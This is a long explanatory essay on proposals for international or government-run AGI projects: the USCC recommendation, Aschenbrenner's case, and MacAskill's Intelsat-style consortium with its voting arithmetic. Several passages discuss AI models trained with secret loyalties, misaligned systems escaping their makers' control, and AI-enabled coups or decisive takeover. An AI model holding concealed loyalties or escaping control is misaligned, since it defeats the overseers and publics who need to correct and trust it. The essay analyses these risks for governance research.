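# International and Multilateral AGI Projects as a Response to Power Concentration

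## How the number of AGI projects affects who holds power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work, and an AGI project is a private or public organisation trying to build it. Most AGI projects today are competing companies. Several proposals, named after older ventures, would give the work to governments instead. One would have the US government run a single programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. A US congressional commission has recommended this, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted it in a 2024 essay. Another would have the United States lead a group of allies with votes weighted by investment, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat. Others would pool public laboratories, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

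The Intelsat and CERN designs are international AGI projects, meaning that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee them. Their supporters hope to prevent power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions and resources that many people used to share. A joint project could also concentrate power, depending largely on whether it replaces existing projects or competes with them. Replacing them is called centralisation, and it happens when several projects merge into one or governments ban all but one. Countries without a leading developer could instead pool their resources to create a new competitor, which would not be centralisation.

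### Who controls frontier AI now

Building advanced AI takes compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. In November 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of all AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting Chinese-made chips.

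The older figures match a snapshot of chip clusters that Epoch AI took in May 2025, whereas the newer ones add up customs and production records over several years, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not show that China's share fell. Smuggling makes that share more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used here as the unit of compute) through 2025. The median estimate would be about a third of all China's compute. The American share seems to be growing. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) gave Epoch AI's figure for the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 as 78%.

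Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its geography suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that build the leading models are a partly different group, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. These developers are closely matched in the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's superintelligence laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The error bars for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap enough that either could have been ahead.

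Chinese developers trail American ones by several months. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. The gap varies. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot beat the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on one set of coding tests. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months, caused partly by export controls. China has more contenders, however. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts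 three leading American developers at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens in China.

### What a merger would change

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the effects of centralising western AGI development. It treats the western field as essentially American and assumes that a merger would need heavy involvement from the US government, possibly amounting to nationalisation.

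Their argument begins with the loss of rivals. A merged project would take over its predecessors' resources. On Epoch AI's median estimates, the five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a project that absorbed them all would have had roughly three and a half times the compute of OpenAI, the largest. Fewer outsiders would also have the expertise to monitor it. If someone inside trained a model with a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve one person or faction, finding it would take skills that competing developers have and most other organisations lack. Competitors would also gain from exposing it. Competing developers also have a commercial reason, which a monopolist lacks, to show customers that their own models are not biased towards the developer.

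A single AGI project could also keep its strongest systems from the public. Competing developers sell better products sooner and at lower prices because they would otherwise lose customers. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future systems that would let people change their lives more than was ever possible before, so going without them would mean a loss of power. Chinese developers reduce this problem for now. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone with enough compute run it. But the faster AI improves, the more a six-month lag would disadvantage outsiders.

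Hadshar and Davidson expect every AGI project to work closely with the US government. The government's attention is limited, so if there are fewer projects, it works more closely with each one. The project gains resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government become less independent of each other. This step is weaker than the other two because, as one reader of the note objected, a government can bind five companies through contracts and emergency powers without merging them first. A merger does, however, remove the chance that one company refuses and carries on outside the arrangement.

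At the extreme, the three effects together raise the risk of a coup. A small group would have sole access to the most advanced systems, few outsiders could detect a secret loyalty in those systems, and there would be fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup.

Hadshar and Davidson grant that how much a central project would worsen the concentration of power depends on how concentrated power already is. AI companies are less independent than their number suggests. Anthropic and Google both rent computing capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceX's own AI arm competes with them. Good design could also narrow the difference. The law could limit a central project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and require it to share its models with many companies that would adapt them and compete to sell them. It could also bar the project from lobbying,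 advertising or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson reply that this sharing would depend on policy, whereas companies in a competitive market share their products to survive. They have seen no plan that explains what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" concludes that centralisation is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, and that strong confidence in the opposite view is unwarranted. The possible benefits are uncertain. A merger would reduce racing among American companies, but regulation might do that too, and competition sometimes raises safety standards. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling compute might lengthen the American lead and give the project time to slow down at the dangerous stage. But bureaucracy might cancel this gain, and China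 might respond by centralising its own projects, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan.

### Theft and misaligned systems

Readers who replied to the note pressed hardest on two arguments for a single project. The first was that its model weights would be harder to steal. If several projects hold models of similar strength, a thief needs to break into only the worst defended, and more projects employ more people who might leak. Hadshar and Davidson agree, but they expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks, and they think the government could provide or impose strong security at several companies. They also point out that better defences would keep out criminals and small states, but China has the resources to keep trying, and a single American project would give it a stronger motive. Centralisation therefore looks better for stopping dangerous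 technology from spreading widely than for protecting a lead over China.

More AGI projects could also raise the risk from misaligned systems, meaning AIs that pursue goals their makers did not intend. One reader compared each project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project has an independent chance *p* of building a system that causes disaster, the chance that at least one of *n* projects does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, the risk is 5% for one project and about 23% for five.

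The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions may not hold. Projects that train similar models by similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one fails. A single project would also build more than one system, and each could go wrong. The number of projects affects *p* too, raising it if racing makes developers careless and lowering it if they police one another. Finally, the argument assumes that one bad system does irreparable harm even when several good ones exist to counter it, which depends on whether attack is easier than defence.

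The disagreement over whether to have one AGI project or several depends on how the danger of misalignment compares with the danger of concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many in the field do, and say that they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could accept their whole argument about power and still want a single project, since it hardly matters who governs a project if its AI obeys nobody. But a single project also carries the risk of a reckless leader. The sitting government chooses who runs a national project, and if that person is reckless, there is no second project to turn to.

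### Could the first project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the same worry about concentrated power and makes a case for a joint project. It is a short work-in-progress note, and its recommendations cover only what becomes more desirable if one takes seriously a particular scenario with four premises, leaving other considerations aside.

1. If developers can align AGI at all, somebody must decide what it obeys. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including where the AI's written instructions are unclear and when someone wants to change them.
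2. AGI might set off an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. That would soon produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.
3. Unless others acted quickly, the project would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
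4. The outcome depends on who runs the project. A private company is least likely to end up ruling, because its government has far more force at its disposal, can watch it and can take it over.

The premise about the board describes formal authority. The people who train a model could make it secretly loyal to them and keep real control while the board believes it is in charge. A seat on the board is therefore worth little without the means to inspect the training.

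Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but it claims only that nobody can rule out one that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. "Concentrated" means that the project can continue without outside suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily do so because they rent nearly all their chips, while Google DeepMind is better placed because its parent company owns an enormous number of them. But each of the leading developers has rivals with similar amounts of compute, and Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that the top developers do not control much of the world's AI compute. A merger would end the domestic rivalry and put most of the frontier developers' compute under one management. Centralising in order to govern the dominant project well would therefore make a dominant project more likely.

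Hadshar and Davidson dispute the claim that superintelligence leads to domination. They think outsiders could bring the risk very low with external oversight, cheap public access to models close to the best, and a duty to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the leader's effective FLOP. Effective FLOP measure the arithmetic operations used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months from hardware growth alone. During an intelligence explosion, the leader might make the same gain much faster. The measures also have to be in force before the leader is strong enough to refuse them.

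If AI develops at ordinary speeds, a government could plausibly take over an AI company before it became dominant, since governments can send police to a data centre and no AI company has an army. But the fast intelligence explosion that would make domination possible also leaves less time to act. Officials may not understand what is happening, or may have come to depend on the company. Even a successful takeover would not spread power. As Forethought says, it would produce a government project anyway, set up in haste and without other countries.

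Forethought prefers a government project to a company because rule by a company would probably mean autocracy under its chief executive, or at best rule by its largest shareholders. It prefers several governments to one because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Yet by its own account, other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment, and a consortium would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power, fewer potential adversaries and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Replacing a company with a consortium would therefore make domination less harmful but more likely. That is worthwhile if an intelligence explosion would let somebody dominate in any case, since a board of elected governments is a better ruler than one executive. But if rivals and suppliers would otherwise hold the leader in check,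 forming a consortium may create a risk of domination that would not have existed without it.

Forethought would limit membership to democracies, chiefly because it thinks the United States would not give up enough power for a global arrangement. It adds that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one. Counting this way gives little weight to the billions of people left out. Votes would be weighted, because under one country, one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would also be fixed, so that no country could gain control by increasing its population, including by creating digital citizens. A supermajority rule, such as requiring two thirds of the votes,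 could stop a member with a bare majority from deciding alone.

Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits or access to the models, along with assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought argues for this partly because a state that expects to be excluded from a world government may steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres. A share of the profits would not remove the dependence that Martinet and colleagues describe for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI capacity that trail the United States and China. If these countries rely on foreign models, the supplier can restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, and if they abstain, they fall behind economically and militarily.

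The arrangement would be interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, when people have thought longer about how to govern such a project and have AI to help them. But by then the project could be more powerful than everyone who signed the agreement. Hadshar and Davidson's question about checks and balances applies here too. A minister who sits on the board can demand an inspection and vote against a plan, which no foreign government can do at a private American company today. But if the board overrules the minister, there may be no rival laboratory left to offer a second opinion or a comparable model. Without rivals, the overseers' power over the project depends on whether they still control something it needs.

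## A US government project: the Manhattan Project model

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the US government funded and directed the building of the first atomic bombs. The AGI proposals named after it call for similar urgency and public funding, but they would leave far more of the work to private companies.

### The commission's recommendation

The official version of this proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved that November, lists ten priority recommendations. The first is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would also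 surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence.

Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and authorize the executive branch to sign them. The secretary of defense would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority level for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others, so the project would get scarce chips and equipment ahead of ordinary customers.

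Taxpayers would therefore pay companies to build AGI. The recommendation doesn't require the companies to merge, so several AGI projects could keep competing, now for government contracts. Even so, power would shift towards the executive branch, which would choose the contractors and decide whose orders came first. Multiyear contracts would also weaken one of Congress's usual means of control, the yearly vote on spending.

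The recommendation has no provision for supervising the project or the finished system, bringing in allies, or sharing profits and models. The commissioners did include oversight elsewhere in the same list, where they asked for congressional committees to be told within 30 days about licences to export to companies on a US trade blacklist. They also called for a coalition of like-minded countries, but its purpose was to align trade and investment policy.

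Critics objected on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarised race on very little evidence. The introduction to the report's summary partly supports them. It lists AI among the industries, including batteries and robotics, that China subsidises to achieve self-sufficiency and global dominance, but it describes no Chinese programme to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, defended the idea by arguing more generally that countries that first exploit a period of rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power.

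Two years later the programme does not exist. In February 2025 Axios (2025) described Congress and the administration as eager to outcompete China and reluctant to regulate AI companies. The commission's priorities changed too. According to The Tribune, its 2025 list began with a new federal body for economic statecraft. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole AI technology chain, from silicon wafers to model weights. The AI proposals covered in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are defensive. One would require independent security assessments before Americans used Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure. Another would make exporters certify that selling advanced AI chips to China does not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

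### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a much fuller argument in Situational Awareness, an essay series published in June 2024, five months before the commission reported. He compares a lead in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader could also disable an enemy's nuclear forces by locating submarines with better sensors and sabotaging launchers with swarms of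 tiny drones.

Aschenbrenner argues that no company should control superintelligence if it is that powerful. In *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, he warns that a chief executive with such a system could overthrow the US government, and that an unvetted employee might go rogue without anyone noticing. He doubts the companies' own safeguards because their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to take him back within days.

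Security is his other main reason. He doubts that any company could protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its first priority. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and data centres would need physical protection that only a state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's work on how to secure such a programme, states that Chinese agents have almost certainly already penetrated all the leading American laboratories. It adds that a national project would also be hard to secure. Moving the same researchers and suppliers under government management would not by itself remove agents already among them.

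Aschenbrenner also thinks that ordinary regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He imagines officials having to decide within days whether to delay the next training run by three months, when safety measurements are ambiguous and new intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. Competing companies might each be unwilling to wait, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. He is not confident that a government would handle this competently, but he has less confidence in start-ups.

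The government takeover Aschenbrenner foresees stops short of full nationalisation. The companies might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or the leading laboratories and cloud providers might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge and form a joint venture with the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He acknowledges that private companies would have an unusually large role for a project involving a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a complete one.

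The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing went from building bombers to the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner gives no rule for deciding when that period is over. Until then, the public would depend on the project's managers for access to the strongest systems, and the managers could always cite some remaining danger to delay that access.

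Foreign countries could join on two sets of terms. Close allies would help build the system. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their parts of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would bring their industry. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Countries outside the alliance, including non-democracies, would receive some of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the allies would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technology with military uses. This copies the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

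Aschenbrenner expects the allies to provide "helpful checks and balances", but he gives them no formal votes and wants all the big new data centres in the United States. The allies' strongest leverage would come from what they supply, and it would last only as long as the project needed it. Britain's experience after Quebec is discouraging, because in 1946 Congress barred by law the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. Countries outside the alliance would be weaker still, because they would have given up their own projects in exchange for promises they could not enforce.

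### What would restrain the US government

A president in charge of superintelligence could use it to stay in office, just as a company's chief executive could use it to seize power. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States already faces this kind of risk from its military, which has long had the force to take over the country. Laws, courts and customs that have lasted for centuries prevent a takeover, including the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials. By his account, Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and he does not want to repeat that.

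*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why these restraints might fail. Anyone who seizes a state by force has so far needed many helpers, such as soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep services running, and a coup collapses if enough of them refuse. A leader with AI systems that can do this work needs far fewer people. The paper raises three concerns: AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

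A single national project is exposed to all three dangers. One arises because a military chain of command is designed to produce obedience to the person at the top. Hadshar and Davidson expect the other two from any merger.

Aschenbrenner describes the same mechanism when he discusses company executives and foreign dictators. A chief executive planning a coup would not need the lab's employees, he says, because AI would already have replaced most of them. In his chapter on China, he warns that a dictator with perfectly obedient robotic forces would never again have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Yet his safeguards for the United States include generals who refuse illegal orders. Their refusal would matter much less if robots did most of the fighting, unless engineers had built the robots to refuse such orders too.

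*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train the government's AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends independent audits for secret loyalties, and access to advanced systems for several institutions rather than one office. A government project could adopt all of these measures, but Congress would have to write them into the law that creates the project, while it can still withhold funding. Relying on judges afterwards would be risky because a court can act only if somebody brings it a case, and a ruling may come too late when conditions change every week, as Aschenbrenner expects.

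The nuclear chain of command is also a strange model for dispersing power, since the US president alone can order a launch. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this sole authority to that of the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harm on a huge scale. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to launch a nuclear first strike, most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Transferring control of AGI from a company to the president would thus replace one powerful individual with another, although the president, unlike a chief executive, is elected and can be impeached by Congress.

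Gibbons also points out that an AI model, unlike a nuclear weapon, can do damage without a leader ordering its use, because large numbers of people can use it for crimes such as cyberattacks once it is released. Rules about who may order a weapon's use would not prevent this. A government that wanted to prevent it would have to control who gets access to the models, which would give it much more influence over everyday life than control of a nuclear arsenal does.

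### How rivals might respond

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, as advocates of a race to superintelligence do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would then see an American project nearing success as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to attack first. A system strong enough to defeat a major power might also escape its makers' control, or let those who command it dominate their fellow citizens. The assumptions that seem to justify a race therefore also make it extremely dangerous. They conclude that both countries would be better off if neither raced, provided that each could verify that the other was holding back.

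Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a related conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If a state bids for sole control of superintelligence, they expect its rivals to sabotage the effort, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, if those fail, through strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks, and its enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want the United States to compete. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promotes their strategy, describes it as combining deterrence, nonproliferation and competition.

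Aschenbrenner had already argued against relying on mutual restraint in Situational Awareness. He writes that the arms-control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With superintelligence, a country that secretly broke a treaty might get permanently ahead in a few months. He thinks a large lead is safer, because a two-year lead would let the United States slow down when its systems looked dangerous, while a two-month lead would leave it no margin. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, which he expects China would accept for lack of a better option.

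The timing is a serious weakness in this plan. China's last chance to prevent an American victory would come at about the time that victory became clear, and Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to attack the other side's data centres before it gets too far ahead. The United States also lacks the lead he wants. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models is closer to the two-month lead he describes than to the two-year lead he wants.

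Both arguments would weaken if nuclear weapons could still deter a superintelligent opponent. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to think they could. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack on its launchers by miniature drones would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. The paper nevertheless assigns a probability of about 70% to the first premise of the sabotage argument, that China would expect to lose its independence if the United States built superintelligence alone. A rival could therefore attack out of fear of an advantage that the United States would never have gained.

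The original Manhattan Project also began with a mistaken fear, as American leaders thought they were racing Nazi Germany. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other armaments needed the materials and workers. The American effort brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, even though there was no German bomb to deter. China today is different, because Chinese companies are plainly competing near the frontier. But this does not establish that the Chinese government is running a crash programme for AGI, which would matter most for the commission's case.

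### What the United States has done instead

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He expected an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. The technical part of this forecast is holding up fairly well. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, said that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave about a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the whole research process by the end of 2028.

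The political part has not come true, although its deadline has not passed. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing with private money, and no merger is in sight. The government has mostly borrowed the Manhattan Project's language. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency to that of the wartime project. The order directed the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. The mission applies AI to science and energy and leaves the leading developers in charge of their own models.

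The government moved closer to those developers in September 2026, when companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would head a new group that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Choosing an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security agencies would get involved, but the companies keep their weights and compute. Because the accord is voluntary, courts also have little to enforce if a company breaks the agreement or officials use their new influence for political ends.

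Supporters of a takeover can argue that waiting makes it harder. If the government will have to step in eventually, Aschenbrenner would rather it did so a couple of years before an intelligence explosion, while there is time to secure the laboratories and build a merged organisation that works. Opponents can point out that the starting position is very different from that of 1942. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that private companies lead AI development and hold the intellectual property and investment, and that governments have already lost the chance to monopolise it. The US government would have to buy or seize a working industry, and it would lose the rivalry between developers that Hadshar and Davidson value as a check on power.

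Congress has not settled on either course. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes lawmakers and the president as far from consensus on the government's role, even though the heads of the leading AI companies are asking for regulation. Baird wants a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts to work out that role quickly. In the meantime, Baird would require embedded independent reviewers, which would allow outside scrutiny without government ownership of the technology.

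## A US-led consortium with weighted votes: the Intelsat model

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and owned the first satellite network that reached every continent. The United States led it from 1964, and its partners shared the cost and the votes. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has proposed running an AGI project in a similar way. The United States would decide most questions alone but need its allies' consent for a few, which would give them more formal power than they would have in Aschenbrenner's coalition.

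### How Intelsat shared control

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States, most of which went to Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The Kennedy administration wanted a network that covered the developing world, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, and it did not want AT&T to have a monopoly. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) to build the system with other countries. COMSAT was a private company, though the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

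The international agreement took only two more years. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) explains that the United States negotiated with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia rather than through the United Nations, where developing countries would have wanted one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted interim terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate.

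Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares, bought the capacity they used and earned a return on their capital. They could also use inventions from the joint work without paying royalties. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the equipment.

Each member's vote matched its share, which the negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. The American share was 61.0%, according to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1%, probably by transposing two digits, since the listed shares add up to 100% only if the American share is 61.0%. Later members could take no more than 17% in total, which kept the American vote above 50.5%.

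The United States could therefore carry an ordinary vote alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions, and Europe could no longer block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

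Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, three years late, and capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT stopped managing the system in 1979. By then Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites, and later from regional systems and fibre-optic cables. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it as well, and in 2001 its members privatised it.

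### MacAskill's proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's proposal and a draft treaty in plain English. It is a work-in-progress note from a line of research that he does not plan to pursue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He has also grown more hesitant since first writing it, and now gives more weight to the possibility that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

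The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares later. MacAskill acknowledges that limiting the founding group to so few countries would be unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

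Members would invest in proportion to their equity and stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member could still train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the models they built.

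MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it would have room to slow down at dangerous moments. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the United States would owe at least $520 billion, and the other eight founders would together owe at least $150 billion.

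Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To prevent the Americans from taking over once AGI existed, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree.

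Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. They would get a share of the profits, access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of their 10% of the equity would be divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

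### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would together hold 15%, and countries in good standing would hold 10%, leaving 23% for sale to other members. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major decisions would need two thirds. MacAskill's note gives the 52% figure for the United States, and the other percentages are calculated from his rules.

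| Whose equity carries votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Everyone's except companies', if companies buy the whole 23% | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Everyone's except that of countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | 100% |

In every case, the United States can win ordinary votes alone and block any major decision. If all equity carries votes, it needs almost 15 percentage points of the vote from others to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have just enough votes to bring the total to 67%.

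The United States would not need that support if companies bought the entire 23% and the project counted votes only over the remaining 77%. It would then have 67.5% of the vote and could pass major decisions alone. Its share would fall below two thirds, however, if other countries bought slightly more than one of the 23 points. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, which suggests that outsiders in good standing would not vote. If they don't, the United States reaches the threshold once companies own 12 of the 23 points.

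The project would sell the 23% in stages, so the American share of the votes could also be above two thirds at the beginning, before any of it was sold. Members would probably choose the developer and set limits on what the AI may obey during that period. To prevent the United States from making these decisions alone, the treaty could count unsold and non-voting shares in the total. It could also copy Intelsat's old rule, which required a margin above the largest member's vote, so no country could satisfy it alone.

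As a further safeguard, MacAskill's main text requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. Each founder counts equally, so the United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty's voting clause omits this requirement. Amendments to the treaty are major decisions, so under the draft, a United States with more than two thirds of the votes could amend the treaty by itself.

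Even with the founders' consent restored, the allies could stop the United States from doing something but could not make it act. Enforcing the agreement is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself. The list does not include changing the 10²⁷ limit or letting an American company exceed it, so the United States could apparently do either by ordinary vote. Deploying a model is a major decision, but the draft does not specify whether that includes using it inside the project to speed up AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin.

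The list is deliberately narrow. The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to get most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries influence over relatively few decisions. This makes American participation more plausible and reduces bureaucracy, but it also makes the allies' protection depend heavily on how the treaty defines those decisions.

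### How AGI differs from satellites

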